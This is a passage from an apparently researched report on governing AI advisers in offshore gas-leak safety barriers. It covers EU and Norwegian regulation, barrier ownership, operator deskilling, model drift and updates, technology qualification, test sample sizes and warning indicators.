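The amendments weakened a duty that matters for operators. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

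The amendments require more information from suppliers. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. A provider can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that nobody should use the system for high-risk purposes.

Norway is outside the EU but takes part in its single market, and is preparing its own law to implement the Act. That law was not yet in place in August, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) ("New EU rules for AI, Norway and the EEA still lag far behind"). *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that the government opened a consultation on the EU's amendments on 30 October, but the consultation changes no existing rules. In a Digi.no opinion piece, *Norske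 bedrifter begår en farlig tankefeil om KI-loven* (2026) ("Norwegian businesses are making a dangerous mistake about the AI law"), an executive at an AI governance company expects the law to pass in 2027 and argues that companies should not wait, because the risk begins when they start using the technology. The company has an interest in that advice, but offshore operators have little reason to wait anyway, because Havtil's orders to Equinor and Vår Energi show that the petroleum regulations already apply.

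### One owner for each barrier function

A company can restore much of the lost accountability itself by naming one owner for each barrier function. On the gas platform, this person would be accountable for the platform's ability to stop a leak from causing an explosion. If the detectors, the adviser and the control room had separate owners, each could report that their own part was working while a fault between the parts went unnoticed, as happened with the alarms on Askepott.

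The owner needs a budget for tests and retraining, and the authority to withdraw the AI adviser or reduce production without the agreement of the people who would lose money. They also need to receive the test results directly. Otherwise, the owner would be another person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

Who owns a barrier also matters. Ryan and colleagues cite the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who proposed assigning conflicting responsibilities to different parties and creating additional oversight bodies. By that reasoning, the owner of the gas barrier should not be someone whose bonus depends on uninterrupted production. But an owner whom managers judge only on leaks might stop production at every doubt. The owner should therefore have to explain decisions to stop and decisions to continue to someone who can judge them.

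Contracts have to give the owner access to what the supplier knows. The supplier should disclose the adviser's known weaknesses and the kinds of leak missing from its training data, announce updates in advance, and let the owner test or refuse them. The contract should also say who retrains the model and who pays for it, and guarantee access to logs and analyses after an incident. KCA Deutag had no such access when it relied on its supplier's analysis of the Novos screens.

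Some risk will remain, and the owner should accept it in writing. Suppose the company has decided that the adviser may miss no more than three of 100 recorded leaks, and a test shows that it now misses six. Retraining will take five weeks. The owner can withdraw the adviser, or keep it in use for those five weeks with a second operator checking every alarm it rates as false. A written acceptance would state:

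- what is wrong and how the owner knows
- why the adviser is staying in use
- which extra precautions apply
- what result would end its use sooner
- the date on which the acceptance expires.

If nobody renews the acceptance by that date, the adviser goes out of service, whereas on Askepott, Novos stayed in use through neglect.

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) similarly argue that people involved with opaque AI in healthcare should voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for it, even for outcomes that are not strictly their fault. This is an ethical argument, not evidence that barriers with owners fail less often. The practical case for ownership is based on the audits and accidents in which warnings reached people who did not have to act on them.

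### Would the owner become a scapegoat?

Naming an owner could simply move unfair blame up one level. After an explosion, the company could use the owner's signature to blame them for conditions that executives had created. Anyone who foresaw this would avoid the role or sign only vague statements.

Safety specialists usually reply that a company needs a just culture, in which people can report mistakes and problems without fear of blame. The company should not punish honest mistakes, but it may punish people who recklessly ignore a known danger. Ryan and colleagues argue that people are more willing to take responsibility in such a culture.

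Two imaginary owners show what this would mean in practice. The first receives the bad test results and asks for money to retrain the adviser and permission to withdraw it in the meantime. An executive refuses both requests, and the owner records the refusal. The second owner receives the same results and ignores them for three months. In both cases the adviser misses a leak and people die. A just culture would hold the executive accountable in the first case and the owner in the second. If the company punishes the first owner, the next owner will learn not to put warnings in writing.

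The example also shows a weakness in the reply, because the executive who refused the money may be the one who decides whom to blame. The record protects the owner only if someone outside that chain of command, such as the safety delegates, the board or the regulator, can read it.

A company cannot promise immunity from the law or the press. Prosecutors may charge an operator even if the company's own investigation treats them fairly, and a written acceptance of risk could become evidence against the person who signed it. It could also help that person, as Ryan and colleagues note that documents showing that someone assessed the risks carefully and followed good practice can support their defence in court. But someone who is careful may still face years of legal proceedings.

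Just culture is also in tension with accountability. Bovens's definition of accountability includes possible consequences, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci value blame partly because it discourages careless behaviour. If owners never face consequences, their accountability may become a formality. The best compromise is probably to hold owners to account for decisions within their power, such as ignoring a test result, and not for the outcome alone. This means questioning an owner who ignored a warning even if no leak followed.

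A just culture needs someone to maintain it too. In their analysis of the Uber crash, Ryan and colleagues treat it as a collective obligation of the company and name no individual responsible for it. They cite research that found pressure to deliver at Uber and staff who felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. A shared obligation can be as easy to neglect as a barrier without an owner, so a senior executive should be accountable for how the company treats people who report problems.

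Companies can check, without waiting for an accident, whether naming an owner for a barrier works. They could measure how long it takes to get from a bad test result to a decision, how many actions staff close without doing the work, and whether staff report more or fewer problems than before. If reports fall while tests keep finding faults, staff probably believe that the owner or the person reporting will be blamed.

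## Decline after introduction: lost skills, ageing models and unreviewed updates

An owner who accepts the gas barrier as sound when the AI adviser goes live can't assume it will still be sound a year later. Operators lose skills they no longer practise. The model becomes less accurate as conditions on the platform change, and updates alter the software the company approved. This can happen without an incident or any decision to weaken the barrier.

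### Skills that people stop using

Once an adviser sorts the alarms, operators get less practice at reading the raw detector signals. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the gradual loss of a skill through disuse. It points out that each decision to leave a task to the AI may be reasonable, even though the decisions together erode the skill.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

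In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

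After the doctors began using AI, their adenoma detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which was also lower than their rate before they had it, although that difference could be due to chance.

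At the same time, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, excluding the first 100 at each centre after the AI was introduced. The doctors may simply have been more rushed. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel, and this could have helped to settle the question. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

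The centre that started with the highest rate, 39.7 percent, also had the largest fall, 12 percentage points. That could happen without any loss of skill if the centre's first three months had been unusually good. Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also noted that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which they thought was hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the doctors found only about 90 advanced adenomas in the whole study, too few to rule out a modest decline.

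#### Later studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

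| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors even while it was on, so they may have relied on it too little to lose much skill. The result also doesn't rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with any change between a fall to about 23 percent and a rise to about 31 percent.

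Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. An effect that fades after the AI is gone would be closer to a habit of relaxed attention than to a lost skill. The Polish situation is more like that of a safety barrier, though, because any failure of an AI adviser on a gas platform is likely to come on a single night during regular use.

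*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over such a long period, which could hide some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Skill loss among doctors who use AI is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

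The evidence on process operators is weaker still. Some drillers on Askepott said they had lost their "feel" for the well, but nobody had measured the loss. Markussen and colleagues warn that operators who usually accept a system's proposals become trained "button pushers" who can no longer monitor the system adequately. They base this on general research into automation and give no figures for how fast the ability fades.

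#### Skills that people never learn

A new operator who has always had the adviser may never learn to judge an alarm without it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) calls this "never-skilling". An experienced operator whose skill has faded may need only practice, but a new one needs the original training. Investigators can seldom tell from an accident whether a person had lost a skill or never learned it. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, for example, mishandled the aircraft after the autopilot disconnected, but the crash alone doesn't show which was true of them.

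Several experiments suggest that AI can hinder learning. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. In the logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked the AI for help did worse once it was removed. The amount of independent reasoning they had kept up mattered more than how often they had asked for help.

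An AI that points things out may build skills instead of eroding them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better than those who had learned without it, though the study included only six doctors. Still, marking a growth on the screen shows trainees where to look, whereas supplying a finished answer lets them skip the reasoning. An AI adviser that only rates an alarm "probably false" is closer to supplying a finished answer.

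In both cases, the organisational cause is that nobody has set aside time for practice. A company that buys an AI adviser to save operators' time is unlikely to schedule hours for them to work without it, unless somebody has made that a condition of using it.

### Conditions that move away from the model

A model can get worse without any change to its software. This can happen through drift, a change in the conditions around the model that makes what it learned in training less applicable. In data drift, the inputs change. On the gas platform, salt might build up on the detectors and weaken their signals. In concept drift, the same inputs come to mean something different. If the platform starts to process gas from a new well, a pattern of signals that used to be harmless might now indicate a leak. Markussen and colleagues add that changes in procedures and staff skills can have the same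 effect.

The accuracy figure can hide drift because it mostly reflects harmless alarms. Suppose an adviser rates 10,000 alarms a year across a company's platforms, and 50 of them come from real leaks, most of which are small.

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless alarms rated correctly | 9,450 of 9,950 | 9,470 of 9,950 |
| Real leaks rated correctly | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.95% | 95.00% |
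| Missed leaks | 5 | 20 |

The adviser misses four times as many leaks, yet its overall accuracy has risen slightly because it does a little better on harmless alarms.

#### What happens to models in use

*High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in pathology, describes the decline of AI models over time as a risk that is neither universal nor inevitable. The often-repeated claim that more than 90 percent of AI models get worse with time comes from an older study, in which 91 percent of 128 combinations of models and datasets deteriorated. The review warns that this figure is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will deteriorate.

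Recent reports from hospitals show what can go wrong, but not how often. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 algorithms that the Mayo Clinic in the United States uses to process medical images. One stopped running because someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the images no longer reached it. Another, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed on images from a new kind of scanner because they were too large. Specialists then had to outline the arteries from scratch, and the median time per case rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

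Those failures were fairly easy to notice because the algorithms produced nothing. A failure is harder to notice when the model still gives plausible answers. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which chronically ill patients are likely to need hospital care, so that nurses can contact them first. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that the results of one blood test shifted across the patient population. Clalit caught the change because it was monitoring the model's inputs. Without that monitoring, nurses would still have received a list that looked normal.

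Live conditions can also differ from test conditions from the start. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's AI for reading mammograms did well on 115,973 past examinations from Britain's National Health Service. When researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, they found that the incoming data differed enough to require a new threshold for flagging suspicious images.

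Drift usually goes undetected because the organisation ended the project at installation. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* says that many institutions use AI without a monitoring arrangement they can sustain. Even the Mayo Clinic, which began using its algorithms in 2019, did not monitor them in earnest until 2024. Before then, it often learned of missing results from the radiologists who were waiting for them.

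### Updates that change what the company approved

A risk assessment describes the system as it was on a particular date. The drilling software on Transocean Enabler had about 300 updates after installation. If each update had a one-in-1,000 chance of introducing a dangerous fault, the chance that at least one of the 300 did so would be 26 percent. That figure leaves out faults that arise only when two updates interact, and 300 updates form 44,850 pairs.

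Such an interaction could occur on the gas platform. Suppose the adviser still labels alarms that score below 30 out of 100 "probably false". In the spring, the developers tidy the operator's screen by hiding alarms that score below 10, after checking that no recorded leak has scored below 15. In the autumn, another team recalibrates the model. This takes 8 points off every score, so the team lowers the labelling threshold from 30 to 22, and every alarm keeps its label.

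Each team has tested its own change and found no problem. But a leak that used to score 15 now scores 7, and the operator never sees it. The original risk assessment assumed that the operator could look at every alarm, and nobody has checked whether that is still true.

Markussen and colleagues write that unwanted side effects of software changes are quite common, partly because complex data flows make it hard to see how one part of a program depends on another. Testing can't cover every combination of inputs. Years of safe operation don't prove the software is safe either, because it may still receive a combination it hasn't processed before.

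#### A better version that loses some cases

An update can improve a model overall but make it worse in particular cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an older and a newer version of one commercial mammography AI on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Both versions score cancer risk from 1 to 10, as in the MASAI trial.

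The newer version was better overall. It gave the top score of 10 to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 642 for the older version. But 11 cancers that had received the top score from the older version no longer did. Among the 200 interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it.

In total, 81 cancers gained the top score and 35 lost it. In a programme like MASAI, where a second radiologist reads only the mammograms with the top score, the mammograms of those 35 cancers would have been read by just one radiologist. For 20 of the 24 interval cancers that lost the top score, both radiologists had originally judged the mammogram normal, so the older version's score was the only warning.

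The researchers used old images, so the update did not affect these women's care, and most screening programmes would reasonably prefer the newer version. But a company that compares only the totals before and after an update won't know which dangerous cases the old version caught and the new one misses.

#### Models that run on the supplier's computers

A company can keep a record of software installed on its own machines, but when a model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can change it without the customer installing anything. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and services of nine major AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offered model names with a date or version number, but only five documented a way to keep using one fixed version. None published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model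 answering requests was the one described in its safety tests.

Some names stay the same while the model behind them changes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through several versions of the model. Providers can also alter the answers without changing the model itself, by changing its standing instructions, the filters around it, or the rules that decide which model answers a request. Abraham and Bucknall looked only at public information, so a large customer might obtain better information by contract.

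*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes to hosted models, found by sending hourly requests to 189 models for more than four months. The changes affected 29 of the models, or about 15 percent. Developers had published most of the affected models for anyone to download, so users might expect them to be stable. The researchers could not confirm the changes, and a detectable change may make no difference to a user's task. When they asked two of the hosting companies, both declined to share details, though one said it made changes regularly.

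These are mostly general-purpose language models, but a gas-leak adviser is more likely to be a small model running on the platform's own computers. The findings would apply directly if the company used a hosted model to summarise alarms or retrieve emergency procedures. The organisational cause is a contract that doesn't require notice of changes, or a company that receives the notices but has nobody to read them.

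### When the declines combine

The three kinds of decline multiply one another's effects. In a made-up example, at first the adviser misses one leak in ten and the operator catches half of those.

| Situation | Leaks the adviser misses | Share of those the operator also misses | Leaks both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| The model drifts | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Operators also lose practice | 20% | 75% | 15% |
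| An update also moves the raw signals to a second screen | 20% | 90% | 18% |

The barrier misses more than three times as many leaks, even though neither the adviser nor the operators look drastically worse at any one step. If the barrier has no single owner, nobody may notice the combined decline.

Lost skills also make drift harder to detect. At the Mayo Clinic, the monitoring team learns of wrong results mainly when the people reviewing results report errors. On the gas platform, operators who no longer recognise bad ratings would report fewer of them. The owner of the barrier could easily mistake the drop in reports for an improvement in the model.

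If the owner discovers the problem and withdraws the adviser, the operators have to manage without it when they are least able to. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, notes that organisations often expect human abilities to return once the system is gone. They may instead lack skilled staff and confidence in people's own judgement. The owner may then keep a poor adviser in use because working without it has become worse.

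### Slowing the decline

#### Scheduled work without AI

Having operators do some of the work unaided is the most direct remedy for lost practice, but it may not be enough. The Polish doctors did 47 percent of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused that fall, alternating between aided and unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked both ways and showed no decline. The logic-puzzle experiment suggests that keeping a skill depends on how much people think for themselves, so an unaided shift with few alarms to judge may do little to maintain it.

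If operators work without the adviser on one shift in ten, the company gives up about a tenth of the time the adviser saves. It also loses the adviser's help with any leak on those shifts. The company can avoid most of this second loss by having operators judge first and see the rating afterwards, which also limits deference.

#### Simulator drills on AI failure

Drills can include situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as an AI adviser that freezes, dismisses a large leak as a false alarm or goes out of service during an alarm flood. Research on medical skills gives a rough idea of how often people need drills. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, reports that skills in defibrillation and emergency airway management decline four to six months after training, while skill in inserting dialysis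 catheters lasts more than a year. *Surgery and technical skill decay* finds no single timeframe for decline. The shortest it reports is 11 weeks, for difficult keyhole-surgery tasks performed by medical students.

Some skill usually remains. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners had kept about 76 percent of their gain in speed and 68 percent of their reduction in errors after a year. All these figures concern hands-on medical procedures, often performed by beginners, and skill at judging alarms may fade at a different rate. A drill every three or four months would be a cautious starting point, and the company could adjust the interval based on the results. For 20 operators, four two-hour drills a year would take 160 working hours, about a tenth of one full-time job, and would also require a simulator and instructors.

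#### Monitoring against fresh labelled cases

To find out whether a model is drifting, someone has to compare its answers with correct ones. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could report a random selection of the X-rays an AI has cleared. Random checks would work poorly for gas leaks, because so few of the cleared alarms are real leaks. In the third year of the earlier example, the adviser rated 9,490 alarms as false, and 20 of those were real leaks. Specialists who rechecked 500 of the 9,490 at random would expect to find only about one missed leak.

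The company would learn more from 100 staged tests, for instance with small, controlled releases of test gas at the detectors. An adviser that catches 90 percent of leaks would miss about 10, and one that catches 60 percent would miss about 40. The tests need to be new each time, because replaying old recordings can reveal that an update has changed the model but may not reveal that the detectors or the gas have changed.

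*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) reports that checking a clinical AI tool's past results by hand takes a prohibitive amount of time and expertise, and that radiologists often resist requests to verify results as they work. Monitoring the inputs, as Clalit does, takes less work because it doesn't require correct answers. It can reveal data drift, but it can miss concept drift, in which the inputs look the same but their meaning has changed.

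#### Fixed model versions

A company can require the supplier to keep the same version running until the company has tested the next one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block an update if it fails set standards for safety and performance. The results from the two mammography versions support adding dangerous cases that the current model catches to these checks, so that the company can see which ones an update would miss. The company's procedure for approving changes determines what happens after a failed check.

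A version number in the contract doesn't prove that a hosted model has stayed the same, so the company also has to test it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that detects subtle changes at about one-thirtieth of the cost of alternatives. The method can alert the company to a change, but it can't show whether the change is dangerous. If the model is part of a safety barrier, it may be simpler to run it on the company's own computers, although the company then has to maintain them.

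Freezing the model version also carries a safety risk. If the older mammography model had been kept, 35 cancers would have kept the top score, but 81 others would not have received it. A frozen model also continues to age as the platform around it changes, so the company still needs new test cases and a budget for replacing it.

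## Qualifying, changing and monitoring an AI-supported barrier

Fixed model versions and fresh test cases help only if the company has decided what the barrier must achieve and what will happen when it falls short. Industries with major-accident hazards already have procedures for making such decisions about new equipment. Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a letter of 21 May to operators, rig owners and onshore facilities, explains how the regulator's existing rules apply to AI.

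Under those rules, a company could take the gas-leak adviser from proposal to operation in seven steps. The details are invented.

| Step | On the gas platform | Organisational weakness it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the barrier functions affected | The adviser affects how quickly the platform detects and isolates a leak. | Nobody has connected the AI project with the barrier. |
| Classify the AI's part in each | It supports the operator's judgement and cannot start or block a shutdown. | Operators and managers disagree about who decides. |
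| Set performance requirements | Operator and adviser together start the shutdown within two minutes in at least 90 percent of leaks. | The developers are pursuing a different goal, such as fewer shutdowns. |
| Qualify people and technology together | Ordinary night crews handle simulated leaks, some with wrong ratings. | The job is too much for the people on shift. |
| Approve the change | The barrier's owner signs a list of assumptions and a fallback plan. | The backup is undefined, or nobody answers for the result. |
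| Monitor it | Technicians test the adviser, and operators practise without it. | Nobody has set aside money for upkeep or time for practice. |
| Withdraw it if it passes a limit | Operators return to the raw signals and a second operator joins them. | Everyone sees the problem, but nobody has to act. |

### What the existing rules require

The order of the first two steps matters. *Annex K* (Hostrup, 2026), a presentation on barrier management under a Norwegian offshore standard, describes first identifying the barrier functions that each area of an installation needs, then defining the systems that perform them. An AI project can easily start instead with a tool that someone wants to use, and its sponsors may then never ask which barriers the tool could affect.

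In Havtil's *AI requires a holistic perspective*, Torleif Husebø, the regulator's head of process integrity, distinguishes AI that affects safety indirectly, often by supporting decisions, from AI connected directly to safety functions such as emergency shutdown. He warns that software that optimises drilling is only a small step from having a safety-critical effect. The gas-leak adviser is formally in the indirect group, but its effect is close to direct if operators nearly always follow its ratings.

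Havtil says that AI that forms part of a barrier function must meet the same requirements for reliability, robustness and independence as the rest of the barrier. Fire and gas detection and emergency shutdown must work independently of other systems, whether or not they contain AI. On the platform, the detectors' alarms must therefore still reach the operator if the adviser crashes. Markussen and colleagues add that a manual override is not an independent barrier if it runs on the same hardware as the AI.

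Under the letter, test criteria must include failures and accidents as well as normal operation, and companies should test how people, the AI and the organisation work together. Companies need enough competent staff to monitor the system at all times, and those staff need training and drills. The maintenance programme has to cover the model's data and find and correct faults and biases in the model.

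These requirements address many of the weaknesses that inspectors found on Enabler and Askepott. However, the letter does not specify how many people are enough or how many simulated accidents a system must pass. A company could write "sufficient staffing" into its own criteria and learn nothing from meeting them. It has to set the numbers itself, and should do so during technology qualification.

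### Technology qualification

Havtil's guidelines recommend a method called DNV-RP-A203. DNV (2019) describes its purpose as a systematic and traceable path from a technology's functions and targets, through the ways it could fail, to the tests and evidence. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Qualification of new technology and barrier elements for use in P&A* (2022) condenses the method into six steps:

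1. Describe the technology, its intended use and the targets it has to meet.
2. Find out which parts are new, because they carry the most uncertainty.
3. Identify how the technology could fail and what risk each failure brings.
4. Plan the tests and analyses needed to address those risks.
5. Carry out the plan and collect the evidence.
6. Check whether the evidence meets the targets from the first step.

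In the case of the adviser, the gas detectors would be familiar but the model would be new. The operator's task would also be new, because judging an alarm with a rating next to it differs from judging the signals alone. A company that lists only equipment in the second step will overlook the new task and probably won't test it later.

The association wrote its guide for plugging old wells, but it considers the qualification process suitable for any technology and offers it to companies that don't have their own. It published the guide in March 2022. Nearly four years later, Havtil ordered Vår Energi to set qualification criteria and meet them before using automated drilling.

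Markussen and colleagues give two reasons why DNV-RP-A203 is not enough for AI. It mainly covers physical components and offers limited guidance on software. Introducing AI may also change which barriers an operation needs, and testing the AI alone would not reveal this. For example, if the adviser makes it harder for operators to recognise a leak, the company may have to replace the manual shutdown with an automatic one, which needs more sensors and more advanced logic.

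#### Readiness levels

On the association's technology readiness scale, level 0 is an unproven idea, level 1 a demonstrated concept, level 3 a small prototype test and level 4 a large one. *TRL Definition*, from the Malaysian oil company Petronas, describes level 6 as a system installed and tested in its intended surroundings and used for less than three years. Level 7, "field proven", requires more than three years of operation with acceptable reliability.

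Companies use somewhat different scales, so a level is hard to interpret without its definition. Equinor rated Novos at level 4, which meant "ready for first use". The industry has used Novos since 2017, which might suggest level 7 on a scale like Petronas', but years of use meet only half of the definition of that level.

AI complicates the three-year criterion because the system in use may change every few months. If the gas platform retrains its adviser annually, no version will ever have a three-year record. DNV argues that each new piece of data an AI system collects could invalidate a conventional certificate, which is normally valid for three to five years. That is true only of systems that keep learning in operation, although the plant around a frozen model still changes.

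Parts that each have a high readiness level may still not work together. *Subsea system readiness level assessment* proposes adding an "integration readiness level" for the connections between technologies and a "system readiness level" for the whole. On Askepott, such a check could have revealed that several applications had no access to Novos's alarms. The proposal covers only connections between technologies, so the check would have to be extended to include the driller.

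Relying on evidence from another setting is risky for the same reason. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what past disasters can teach AI developers, describes how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence to justify it on the 737 MAX airliner. The airliner's version had important differences that Boeing had not explained to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

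### How many tests are enough

Suppose the company wants to show that the operator and the adviser together fail in at most 1 percent of leaks. If they really failed in exactly 1 percent, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. To have 95 percent confidence, the company needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

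It therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to 473.

| Highest acceptable failure probability | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Real leaks are too rare to provide these numbers. The study of Norwegian gas leaks from 2008 to 2011 found 56 sizeable ones, or 14 a year across all the installations it covered. At that rate, collecting 299 leaks would take more than 21 years, even if every installation used the same adviser and never changed it.

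The company may not need to demonstrate a failure probability as low as 1 percent, though. A barrier that a person must activate can be credited with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which corresponds to a failure probability of 10 percent. Demonstrating that takes only 29 trials without a failure. At half an hour per trial in a simulator, 29 trials take about 15 hours, compared with 150 hours for the 299 trials needed to demonstrate 1 percent. A manager who wants to claim more than a tenfold reduction needs an additional independent barrier as well as more tests.

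A good arrangement can still fail the test. If the operator and adviser actually fail in 5 percent of leaks, half the permitted rate, they have only a 23 percent chance of completing 29 trials without a failure. The company may therefore be tempted to repeat the test until the arrangement passes. An arrangement that fails in exactly 10 percent of leaks has about a 5 percent chance of passing a single test, but a 38 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. The company should therefore decide before testing how many trials to run and how many failures to allow, and keep the results of every attempt.

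#### What simulation can supply

A simulator can supply the failures and accidents that Havtil wants test criteria to cover, which normal operation may not produce for years.

Simulated trials support a claim about real leaks only if the simulated leaks resemble real ones. Suppose the wind carries gas away from the detectors in 5 percent of real leaks, and the simulator leaves this out. The arrangement could pass all 299 trials, and the company could correctly conclude that it fails in no more than 1 percent of leaks like those simulated. If the arrangement always fails when the wind carries gas away from the detectors, it could still fail in almost 6 percent of real leaks.

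Kroll and colleagues point out that such testing depends on anticipating every situation the system will meet. Running more trials can't make up for a situation that was left out. The trials also have to involve different operators, because 299 successes by one experienced crew would be weak evidence of how a new operator would perform on a night shift. People in a simulator also expect something to happen, so they probably react faster than they would after months without a leak.

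Some AI systems can give different answers to the same input. Markussen and colleagues note that this undermines the usual check after a software change, in which developers rerun old tests and look for the same results. They recommend that the industry investigate how to qualify and maintain such systems, develop common guidelines for AI, and look for ways to detect unsafe conditions automatically instead of relying on operators to notice them. A company building a small gas-leak adviser can avoid this testing problem by choosing a model that always gives the same answer to the same input.

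### Managing change

Qualification shows whether an arrangement can do its job. Management of change is supposed to preserve that ability, but the procedure only works if someone recognises that a change is happening.

Changes to the software are the easiest to spot. The adviser's version history will not show if the platform starts taking gas from a new well, loses its second night operator or calibrates its detectors less often. Markussen and colleagues warn that companies could use an AI system's analyses to justify longer intervals between equipment tests, so that dangerous faults stay hidden for longer. A maintenance planner could approve the longer intervals without thinking of them as a change to the barrier.

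The Norwegian rules contain a practical remedy. Companies must state the assumptions behind a decision so that someone can follow them up. For the gas-leak adviser, the list might include:

- two operators are available at night
- technicians calibrate the detectors every six months
- the gas comes only from the wells in the training data
- the operator can see the raw signals for every alarm
- the model and its alarm threshold stay as tested.

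Anyone proposing a change would check it against this list, and a change that breaks an assumption would reopen the relevant part of the qualification. Removing the night operator would require new simulator trials with one person, even though the software had not changed. Hiding low-rated alarms would break the fourth assumption, however carefully the developers had tested the new screen.

The company also has to assess the combined effect of small changes. Repeating all 29 trials after each of 300 updates would take 8,700 trials, which is impractical. The company could instead run a short set of dangerous cases after every update and the full set twice a year, or sooner if an update breaks an assumption. Between full tests, the short set might miss interactions between updates, so the barrier's owner should explicitly accept that risk.

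Written records help people trace why a system behaves as it does, but Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation can become one of the "expensive but meaningless rituals" that the accounting scholar Michael Power described. KCA Deutag's records of cancelled and closed actions on Askepott were informative only to the inspectors who read them later. An action on the adviser should stay open until someone other than the person responsible has checked the result.

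### Warning signs and their traps

Once the adviser is in use, the company needs warning signs that appear before a leak. *Safety barrier management*, a paper on the oil and gas sector, combines early-warning indicators with a model of how barriers perform as technical conditions worsen. It highlights the importance of management but relies on simulation and does not cover AI. Nobody has established how well the following indicators predict the failure of an AI-supported barrier.

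| Indicator | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How often operators overrule the adviser | A fall may mean that they have stopped checking it. | The rate also falls if the model improves. |
| Response times in drills | Slower responses may mean overload or lost practice. | Operators who expect a drill respond faster than usual. |
| Overdue upkeep | A growing backlog may mean that nobody has funded testing or retraining. | Staff can shrink the backlog by extending deadlines or closing unfinished tasks. |
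| Time since each operator last worked without AI | A long gap may mean that skills are fading. | A shift with no alarms counts as practice but provides none. |

Combining indicators makes them easier to interpret. Suppose operators overruled 8 percent of the adviser's ratings in January and 3 percent in December, and that drills in each of those months included 20 deliberately wrong ratings. If operators caught 15 in January and 14 in December, they probably overruled fewer ratings because the model had improved. If they caught only eight in December, they have probably started to defer to the adviser.

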